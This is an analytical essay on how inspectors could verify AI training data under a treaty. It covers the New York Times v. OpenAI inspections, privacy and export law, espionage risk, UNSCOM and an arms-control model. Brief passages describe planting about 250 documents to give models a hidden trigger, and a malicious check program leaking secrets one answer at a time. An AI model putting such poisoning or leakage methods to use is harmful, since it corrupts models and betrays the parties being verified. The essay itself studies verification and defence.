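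The newspapers wanted to find every one of their works, but a verifier may only need to know whether banned material makes up a meaningful share of the data, which is easier because a random sample can show it. If one document in a thousand is attack code, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share is one in a million, the sample would have to be a thousand times larger, and the verifier would have to rely on search instead. Search is harder for a verifier than it was for the newspapers, which had the exact text of every article they were looking for.

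The details of OpenAI's training data seem to have stayed secret. The public copy of the 2026 motion still hides the names of many datasets, and the newspapers' public filings include the number of works they found but not the data mixture. This suggests that supervised reading can protect a developer's secrets even from determined opponents. The inspectors bore much of the cost, including travel, experts and software. Wealthy newspapers can afford this when they hope to win large damages, but a small international inspectorate might struggle to pay for inspections at several developers every year.

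The inspection rules also gave the newspapers no way to check that OpenAI had shown them everything. OpenAI promised to provide the data it could find "after a reasonable search", and the order used no hashes to link the files to the finished models. OpenAI had already deleted two datasets of pirated books, Books1 and Books2. The newspapers had to rely on the court's power to question OpenAI's staff and punish the company for hiding evidence. Judge Wang has used some of that power, recalling Monaco and, in March 2026, ordering OpenAI to hand over 88 million chat logs and parts of its president's journal, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

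A treaty inspectorate would have no such powers unless governments granted them, and a rival state is unlikely to let foreign inspectors question its engineers under oath. The inspectorate would need a sealed record made before training to show that the files it is given are the right ones. It would also need a deadline for fixing breakdowns, because an inspector whose search keeps crashing may be unable to tell an accident from obstruction. In 2026, OpenAI and the newspapers were still arguing before a judge over whether the breakdowns in their case were accidents or obstruction.

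## Which privacy and data-export laws stand between an inspector and the data?

Training data contains a lot of personal information, and most privacy laws treat showing it to an inspector as a disclosure. Some laws also restrict giving data to foreign governments, and a developer can break them even if the files never leave the building.

### Where the personal data sits

Most of the personal data in a pipeline probably comes from web pages, where crawlers collect forum posts, staff directories, court reports and obituaries. Licensed datasets, such as a hospital's case notes, are smaller but can be much more sensitive.

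Users' chats can be even more revealing. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) wrote that people use ChatGPT to plan household budgets, write wedding vows and learn about a loved one's illness. Business customers send their own files through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI tells these customers "your data is your data", signs health-privacy agreements with them and will keep none of their data if they ask. It normally trains on their files only at their request, for example when a law firm pays for a model fine-tuned on its own contracts.

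Contracts with customers and suppliers can block an inspection even where privacy law allows it. A typical confidentiality clause lets the developer disclose files when the law requires it, often after warning the other party. That exception would cover an inspection ordered by statute but not a voluntary one. New contracts could name the verifier as a permitted reader. For existing contracts, the developer needs the other party's consent or a law that overrides the contract.

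### Why removing names isn't enough

In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. New York Times reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people who shared her surname. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on December 10 to keep users' chats from the Times, cites a law review article on "the surprising failure of anonymization".

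A chat usually reveals more about the writer than a search does. For example, someone might mention being a vet in a town of 12,000 people and having newborn twins. The town may have six vets, and probably only one of them has newborn twins. A program that removes names and phone numbers would leave these details in.

Removing more detail can make the data useless to an inspector. When OpenAI first handed over a large set of chats in December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation by Judge Ona Wang's estimate. According to the News Plaintiffs, she called the result "unusable". A later version with fewer redactions still hid some of the newspapers' names and web addresses, which the plaintiffs needed for their searches. An inspector looking for attack code would lose less, because the code is still evidence without the name of the person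 who asked for it.

Privacy and data-export laws differ in how they treat anonymised data. In the EU, data stays personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual. The EU's top court ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that a file can be personal data for the company that holds the key to the names but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling helps an inspector with few resources more than one whose government has large databases to match against the file. The American rule on bulk data applies even to anonymised and encrypted records.

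### Europe: a reason to disclose and a reason to transfer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers developers based in the EU and foreign developers that offer services to people there. It also covers public information, so a forum post with its author's name is still personal data after a crawler copies it. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

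Two GDPR principles limit what an inspector may read. Purpose limitation means that a company may use personal data only for the purposes stated when collecting it, or for compatible ones. A user in Lyon who lets a developer train on a chat about a rash has not agreed to let a foreign official read it. Data minimisation means that the company may use only the data that the purpose requires. An inspector checking for attack code should therefore sample code and security text, not medical chats.

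The developer also needs one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6 of the GDPR for the disclosure. A legal obligation is the most useful of these for inspections, but it must come from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so a Chinese or American statute cannot create one. The EU AI Act creates some obligations of this kind towards Europe's own regulators.

If the data goes to a country outside the EU or to an international organisation, the developer needs a second justification for the transfer. Reading data remotely counts as a transfer. The EU has recognised some countries' privacy protection as adequate, but not China's. In May 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because TikTok staff in China could open European users' data and the company had not shown that the data was properly protected. TikTok appealed.

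Under Article 48, a demand from a foreign court or authority has no legal force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which Europe's privacy regulators sit, interprets the article broadly. Its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply it to every way in which a company in the EU could make personal data accessible to a foreign authority. This would cover a foreign authority's inspector who reads the data on a screen in Paris, even without taking a copy home.

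Article 48 still allows a developer to disclose data without an agreement if it has another legal basis and another ground for transfer. But the EDPB considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority is exercising its powers, rules out performance of a contract as a basis, and accepts the developer's own legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances.

A treaty could solve both problems by creating the legal obligation and setting out safeguards for the transfer. But if the treaty only provides for cooperation between governments, a company should generally refer a foreign inspector to its own national authority. Inspectors could approach developers directly only if the treaty explicitly allowed it.

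### America: the bulk-data rule

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, although regulators can punish a company that breaks its own privacy promises. The main American obstacle to a Chinese inspector is the Department of Justice's rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which prohibits or restricts certain data transactions with "countries of concern." CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists six: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The Department's rule took effect in April 2025, and all of it has applied since October 6, 2025, according to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026).

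The rule applies once a set of data covers more than a certain number of Americans.

| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genetic sequences | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
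| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

The rule applies to the total disclosed over twelve months, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting one large disclosure into many small ones. Data about government employees or sensitive government sites can fall under the rule in any quantity.

Two features of the rule make it less of an obstacle to inspections than it looks. It excludes information that anyone can read on open websites, and therefore most crawled text. It also covers only data sales, licensing and similar commercial transactions, and agreements with suppliers, employees and investors. An unpaid inspection may fall outside all of these. This would be less clear if China made inspection a condition of selling a model there, because the developer would then receive something valuable in return for access.

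A treaty would remove most of the doubt, because the rule exempts data transactions required or authorised by federal law or by an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The Justice Department can also license transactions.

### China: ask the authorities first

China's restrictions cover much more than personal data. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving any data stored in mainland China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, from the same year, applies the same rule to personal information. Both articles require the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, which leaves the government free to agree to mutual inspections.

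Neither article defines "law-enforcement body". A treaty inspector who cannot arrest or fine anyone might not count as one, but few Chinese companies would want to rely on that. If the consequences are serious, a company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence.

The Data Security Law also defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. Read literally, this definition covers a list of hashes and the result of an automated check. A Chinese developer would therefore be wise to get approval before giving a foreign agency even a sealed record.

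Ordinary exports of personal information can require a government security assessment, a standard contract or certification, depending on how much data is involved and how sensitive it is. Exporting "important data", meaning information that could harm national security or the public interest if it leaked, also requires a security assessment. Since March 2024, companies have not had to treat data as important unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is.

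State-secrets law is harder to plan around. The 2024 revision requires government bodies and other organisations to protect data that becomes a state secret when combined, even if the separate pieces are harmless. A training set combines more data than almost any other collection. The state's secrecy offices decide unclear cases. Illegally giving state secrets to foreigners can lead to life in prison in the worst cases, so a developer's staff would have strong personal reasons to want written clearance before an inspection.

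### A Chinese inspector in California, an American one in Hangzhou

Suppose the two countries ban training on attack code, and each sends an inspector to read 3,000 documents drawn at random from the other's training data. Each sample contains 2,700 web pages and code files, 200 passages from licensed archives and 100 user chats.

In California, the bulk-data rule poses no problem for most of the web pages because they are public. A hundred chats are far too few to reach the thresholds for health or financial records. But the rule counts the ability to read data as access, even if no one reads it. If the inspector's computer is connected to the whole collection, the developer may have given access to the records of millions of people. The developer should first copy the 3,000 documents to a separate machine.

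Whether an inspector can see the licensed passages depends on the suppliers' contracts. Export controls may also apply, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Published material is exempt, but a developer might need a licence to show a foreign inspector an expert's unpublished answer about chip design.

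Some of the 100 chats may come from Europe. The developer can usually tell from the account and leave them out. It can't do the same for web pages, because they don't usually state the nationality of the people they mention. Leaving out European chats would also let the developer hide banned material among them, unless the inspector can run an automated check on them.

A developer in Hangzhou cannot approve an American inspector's request itself. It would pass the request to the Chinese authorities, who would probably want to check the sample of training data for state secrets before the inspector saw it. The inspector could not avoid this by reading the sample from Washington, because China treats remote access from abroad as a data export.

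Screening lets officials remove the documents that the inspector is looking for. The developer should seal the record and draw the sample before screening starts, so that the inspector at least knows how many documents are missing. If officials remove 30 of the 3,000 sampled documents, up to 1% of the sample could be banned material, ten times the 0.1% that a sample of this size would normally detect. An automated check on those 30 could resolve most of that uncertainty.

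The United States and China have reached a similar compromise before. For years China refused to let American inspectors see the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. After Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, the two governments signed an agreement in August 2022, and the inspectors read complete files in Hong Kong that autumn. They could view but not copy some details, including personal information. China approved this access without repealing its data laws, though it had a strong financial reason to agree, and company accounts are less sensitive than an AI developer's training data.

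The table shows roughly where the law stands at each access level.

| Access level | Chinese inspector in California | American inspector in Hangzhou | If the data includes Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Lawful | Lawful if it reveals no state secrets or important data | Lawful if it describes no individual |
| Sealed record | Lawful | Safest with official approval | Lawful if the hashes include secret random strings |
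| Automated check | Probably lawful if the answer is only pass or fail | Official approval for the program and its answers | The developer needs a legal basis to run the check, but the answer is not personal data |
| Supervised reading | Lawful for most public text; a treaty is safest for chats and licensed records | Official approval and secrecy screening; a treaty would make these routine | In practice needs a treaty, or the removal of Europeans' data |
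| Full copy | Needs a treaty or new legislation to be safe | Needs approval and probably a security assessment; a treaty exception is the realistic route | Needs a treaty, and would still be hard to square with data minimisation |

### How a court weighed ChatGPT users' privacy

The newspapers that inspected OpenAI's training data in a locked room also wanted to see users' conversations with ChatGPT, to find out how often it repeated their articles. Their request gave American judges an unusually large case in which to weigh users' privacy against inspection.

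On May 13, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats it normally erases within 30 days of a user deleting them. The newspapers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI objected that nobody had produced evidence of this. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the order covered even data that people had a statutory right to have erased, and that the judge thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

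The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs as of September 26, 2025, and the court approved their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Maatman and colleagues attribute this exception to privacy compliance. The exception did not cover accounts linked to websites that the newspapers had listed, so OpenAI had to keep those accounts' logs wherever they came from.

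By then, the argument was about how many chats OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The newspapers later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out chats from business and API customers.

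In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the newspapers' works. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she thought a complete analysis required even chats that seemed irrelevant. In a November *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the newspapers' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI also told the judge that courts don't let people suing Google dig through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

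District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

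Two months later, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chats. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and recently discovered. According to Bloomberg Law, the chats dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. The two sides were to work out privacy safeguards in a confidential meeting.

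The same judge has refused OpenAI's request for chat logs of the Times's own use of AI. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that checking more than 80,000 entries for privileged material would have taken over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. Judge Wang found those logs irrelevant to the main issue and the expense disproportionate. In both disputes, she weighed how much the logs would help against the burden of producing them, and she treated privacy as a burden that safeguards could reduce.

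A verifier with a clear question and good safeguards could expect similar treatment from an American court, but only if a law gave it the right to request the data. The safeguards also worked because the readers were American lawyers and experts, whom the judge could punish for a leak, unlike a rival state's inspectors.

### Is privacy a pretext?

The newspapers suing OpenAI think it used privacy as an excuse. They say that by June 2023 the company had already assembled 78 million de-identified chats for Project Giraffe, its work against regurgitation. They say it still held those chats during the months it spent telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. Judge Wang wrote that OpenAI had either meant to produce the 20 million and changed its mind, or had de-identified them as a tactic or for some unexplained reason, and that neither possibility looked good for the company.

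Others doubt that OpenAI's practices match its arguments. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. Two ChatGPT users have since sued OpenAI, alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If that is true, OpenAI already shows chats to outsiders for its own business purposes.

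But some people with nothing to gain from OpenAI's defence also saw a privacy risk to its users. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody notified the users or asked for their consent, and doubts that anonymisation will protect them.

A verifier can ask the developer for another way to answer the same question, such as an automated check or a sample without the chats, and treat a refusal of every alternative as a bad sign. It doesn't need to work out the company's motives. OpenAI would have passed that test in October 2025, when it offered to search the chats itself, although the newspapers had little reason to trust its searches. Offering to run an agreed program that the verifier could inspect would have been better.

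The developer could also remove personal details when it creates the custody record, before anyone has a reason to stall. This seems to require little staff time. In a sworn statement in August 2025, OpenAI's Vincent Monaco estimated that de-identifying 20 million chats would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it.

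## How far does the risk of espionage limit the access a state would grant?

Removing names from users' chats protects the users, but an inspector can still learn a great deal about the developer and its government. A state that admits a rival's inspectors has to assume that some of them report to an intelligence service, so it will judge a proposed inspection by everything a trained observer could learn while getting to the data.

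### What an inspector could learn besides compliance

The most valuable thing stored near the training data is the model. The computers that hold the data usually share a network with the training code and the saved copies of the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Weights are also easier to carry than data. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, while the text OpenAI copied for the newspapers to search took up several hundred terabytes. An inspector who connects a device or runs a program inside the data centre might be able to reach the weights, but one who reads documents on an isolated machine cannot.

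Inspectors also see how the developer protects itself, such as how it screens visitors and how quickly staff notice unusual network activity. They meet engineers, and a custody record may name the people who approved each step. An intelligence service could use those names to decide whom to recruit.

Some of the data may belong to the government. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer fine-tunes a model on military documents, a rival could learn from a directory of its datasets what the armed forces want the model to do, even if the inspector never opens a file.

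A saboteur who knows which websites a developer crawls and how its filters work also has a better chance of planting pages that get through and teach the model something harmful. It may not take many pages. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes used about 250 planted documents to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden trigger. Developers therefore have a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep their filters secret.

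### Thefts from AI companies

Rivals and criminals already have other ways to get this information. The best-documented thief is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. During those months, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

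A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

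Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A disorganised insider stole files from Google for most of a year. The case is weak evidence about Chinese intelligence, but it is some evidence about insiders. A supervised inspector has far less time and access than an employee, though probably better training.

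Outsiders have also breached AI developers and their suppliers. In early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI's internal messages, including staff discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems that hold its models. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services, and the infected versions were online for about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how the attack reached Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce training data for developers including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About four terabytes of data leaked, possibly including details of how several developers select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor. A hacking group began auctioning the files, so a foreign government may have been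 able to buy them.

Published assessments suggest that AI developers can't yet keep out a determined state. In 2024 the think tank RAND set out five levels of security for model weights and judged that no developer could yet reach the highest, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its most capable model. The company said this was meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target it.

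If a developer's security is so weak that a rival's spies can already reach its training data, an inspection adds little to what they know. The extra risk from inspectors grows as security improves, because an inspection becomes one of the few ways left to get close to the data.

### How American intelligence used the UN inspections of Iraq

The UN weapons inspections in Iraq are a well-known example of inspectors helping spies. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq hid much of what it had, so UNSCOM began to listen in on the Iraqi units that were hiding it.

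According to TIME, the American inspector Scott Ritter persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply radio scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his colleagues worried that an Iraqi search would expose them. They were also getting far more recordings than they could handle.

The United States then installed its own equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security services. The Clinton administration said UNSCOM had asked it to. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Washington gave Butler and his American deputy the parts of the traffic relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used information on the security services gathered this way to help choose targets for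 its December 1998 air strikes.

Another operation was apparently kept secret from UNSCOM itself. In 1996 the commission installed a system to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, recounts a Washington Post report that the American technicians who installed it hid antennas in the equipment. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. Butler and his predecessor denied knowing about it.

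A White House spokesman disputed part of this story in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, saying that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM and that it used no intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the regime. Ritter went further than the newspapers, claiming that an inspection team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. He did not offer proof of all his claims.

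American officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, saying that the same institutions guarded its illicit weapons and its leader. That was a fair description, since even an honest inspector looking for weapons in those institutions would have learned how they protected Saddam.

The newspaper reports made it harder to restart the inspections, which Iraq had already stopped in August 1998. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. UN employees can still spy for their home countries, and a rule about staff would not have helped anyone find the antennas. A developer would have the same worry about any device or checking program that a rival's technicians installed beside its training data.

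### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of cheating, which a state could remove by letting the other side inspect whatever it likes. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to do this because the inspectors would also learn things that help in a fight. This conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets is called the transparency-security trade-off.

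The model has two states. A is the watcher, and B is the state that might cheat. In each period they divide something worth 1 in total. B can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, and can secretly invest in a forbidden capability. A can respond with conflict, a term that covers war, limited strikes, sanctions and an arms race. A may detect B's investment before it succeeds, and finds out at once if it does.

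A deal with monitoring is possible only if two conditions hold, which Coe and Vaynman call Proposition 3. The first deters secret cheating:

δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

The second keeps both sides from openly breaking the deal:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The table explains the symbols and gives assumed values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
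|---|---|---|
| δ | How much each side values the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret investment succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | Cost to B of one period's investment | 0.1 |
| τ_o | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded, when B is open to monitoring | To be found |
| W_n^B | B's value from conflict after its cheating has succeeded | 8 |
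| V_c^B | B's value if there is no deal and B is closed | 2 |
| V_p^B | B's value if A catches and punishes it | 2 |
| W_o^A | A's value from conflict while B is open | To be found |
| S | What the deal is worth to both sides together, beyond what they would get under punishment | 2 |

All the values add up future periods, so the most the two states can share is 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 here.

The left side of the first condition is what B risks by cheating. A can withdraw the benefits of the deal, S, if the cheating succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and A detects it. The right side is what B can expect to gain, minus the cost. With the values in the table:

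0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ_o) × 2 ≥ −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 2)

0.36 + 1.44τ_o ≥ 0.98

τ_o ≥ 0.43

Monitoring therefore has to catch at least 43% of attempts in each period.

The second condition adds up what the two sides could get by walking away. A could use what its inspectors have learned and start a conflict, worth W_o^A. B could throw the inspectors out and start investing openly. If these two options together are worth more than 10, no division of the benefits can satisfy both sides. The 1 at the start is the current period, which they have already shared out. Here:

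1 + 0.9W_o^A − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2) ≤ 10

3.78 + 0.9W_o^A ≤ 10

W_o^A ≤ 6.9

Without a deal, A gets 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, so the inspections may add only about 0.9 to A's payoff from a conflict.

Whether a deal exists depends on how much useful information A gains with each improvement in detection. Suppose A's own spies would catch 10% of attempts without B's help. If every extra ten percentage points of detection add 0.1 to A's value from conflict, that value is about 6.3 at the 43% detection needed to deter B. This is below 6.9, the level above which A would attack, so a deal exists. If every ten points add 0.4, A's value passes 6.9 at only 33% detection and reaches 7.3 at 43%. Any inspection good enough to deter B would then tempt A to attack, so there is no deal.

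The example fixes the punishment values, so B always gets 2 when A catches it. In the full model, a better-informed A would punish B by starting a conflict on terms better for A, which changes both V_p^B and S. The deal in the easier case would survive this, but monitoring would have to catch at least 48% to 79% of attempts, depending on whether A's advantage comes at B's expense or makes the conflict less destructive.

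In the model, a state can also have a reason for secrecy other than hiding cheating. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that a state without a deal stays closed even when its rival already knows that it is arming, because openness would still weaken it in a conflict.

### Three tests from history

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's example of a trade-off that nobody could resolve. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction was at Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected him, while the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.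 American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspections could have detected the change. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". It had promised to help defend France against Germany, and an inspection would have shown France how poorly equipped Britain was to do so.

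The trade-off eased during negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and secret factories.

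From 1986 the United States asked for intrusive inspections at only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American negotiators knew that this arrangement would miss some violations but thought it would catch enough. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals invoked secrecy mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

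These cases fit the model well, but the evidence comes largely from what officials said about the risks of inspection. Officials have reasons to exaggerate those risks, as the Soviet generals apparently did. Coe and Vaynman also chose only a few cases, although the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Domestic politics is another possible explanation for the failed agreements. Coe and Vaynman answer that politicians fight over verification because the trade-off is severe. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell objections based on the trade-off from ordinary hostility to a deal.

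### Does the model fit training data?

Training data looks like a poor subject for arms control on a broader test. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. The study finds almost no agreements where both problems occur, as with drones and cyber weapons, and calls this combination a "dead zone".

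Training data seems hard to open to inspection because its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is used so widely. The same exploit can teach a model to attack software or to defend it, and one data pipeline serves customers in every industry. Vaynman and Volpe find that states have accepted intensive inspections of nuclear technology, whose military and civilian uses are also hard to distinguish but which has few uses overall. A ban on one narrow kind of data, such as certain pathogen sequences, might be closer to the nuclear case if inspectors could check compliance without seeing the rest of the pipeline.

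It is easier to limit what inspectors can spy on when they are checking files rather than buildings. Iraq could not remove Saddam Hussein's private rooms from a palace before inspectors arrived, but a developer can copy a random sample of its training data to a separate machine in another city. The inspector then learns nothing about the data centre and meets few of its staff. The hard part is showing that the sample came from the real training data, and the sealed record is meant to do this.

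Copying makes the trade-off worse by imposing a loss on the monitored state that appears in neither of the model's conditions. In the model, what A learns is useful only in a conflict. The layout of an air base, for example, is of little use to a neighbour that never attacks it. But a stolen AI model or filter program is useful straight away, even if both sides keep the deal. The monitored state would therefore want compensation before it let anyone in.

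A leak is also permanent. In the model, B can shut out the inspectors and return to the position of a closed state, but it can't take back a leaked copy of the weights, so it has to treat the first visit as irreversible. How much this matters depends on the secret. A data recipe may lose most of its commercial value within months, and a developer can change its passwords and guards, but the contents of a military dataset could stay sensitive for decades.

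Coe and Vaynman expect a mild trade-off between transparency and security where civilian firms with no role in defence own the sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs. By this reasoning, private ownership should make inspections easier. American AI developers fit the description only in part, because some of their customers are in the military. Private ownership also means that the government negotiates the treaty while the company loses its trade secrets. The government may accept that loss in return for a treaty it wants, and the company may then exaggerate the danger to national security to avoid being inspected.

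The United States may have more to lose from espionage than China. Moonshot publishes the weights of its main models, so an American inspector in its data centre could steal little besides unreleased models and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States wanted inspections more than the Soviet Union did, partly because American society was already open.

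The model's numbers also depend on what a treaty bans. The next table changes one value at a time and keeps the others as before.

| Assumption | Detection needed | A's highest safe value from conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 43% | 6.9 |
| Cheating succeeds sooner (λ = 0.3) | 78% | 6.3 |
| Successful cheating is worth less (W_n^B = 7) | 31% | 7.1 |

A developer can cheat in days by fine-tuning an existing model on banned files, whereas building a missile takes years. If λ rises to 0.3, no deal is possible even in the easier case above, because A's value from conflict would be about 6.7 by the time detection reached 78%.

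For some kinds of data, however, a state may gain little by cheating. Moonshot's model scored less than ten percentage points lower on its hacking tasks when the security material was left out. A state would hardly risk a treaty for a gain of that size, so a ban on such data would need less monitoring, but it would also achieve less. The bans that matter most cover data that makes a decisive difference to what a model can do, and states would be most tempted to break those.

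### Could confidential checks loosen the trade-off?

Supporters of technical verification can answer that the trade-off depends on the method. In the model, automated checks and zero-knowledge proofs make violations easier to detect with little effect on what the watcher would gain from conflict, because they reveal little beyond the result of the check. The INF sensor did the same for missiles. Coe and Vaynman also show that a deal never needs monitoring that catches every violation.

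Restricting a program to yes-or-no answers protects large secrets much better than small ones. Each answer can leak at most one bit, so leaking 2.8 terabytes of weights would take more than 22 trillion answers. But a malicious program that could read a typical 256-bit encryption key would need only 256 answers to leak it. The parties would therefore have to keep the program away from everything except the data and limit the number of questions.

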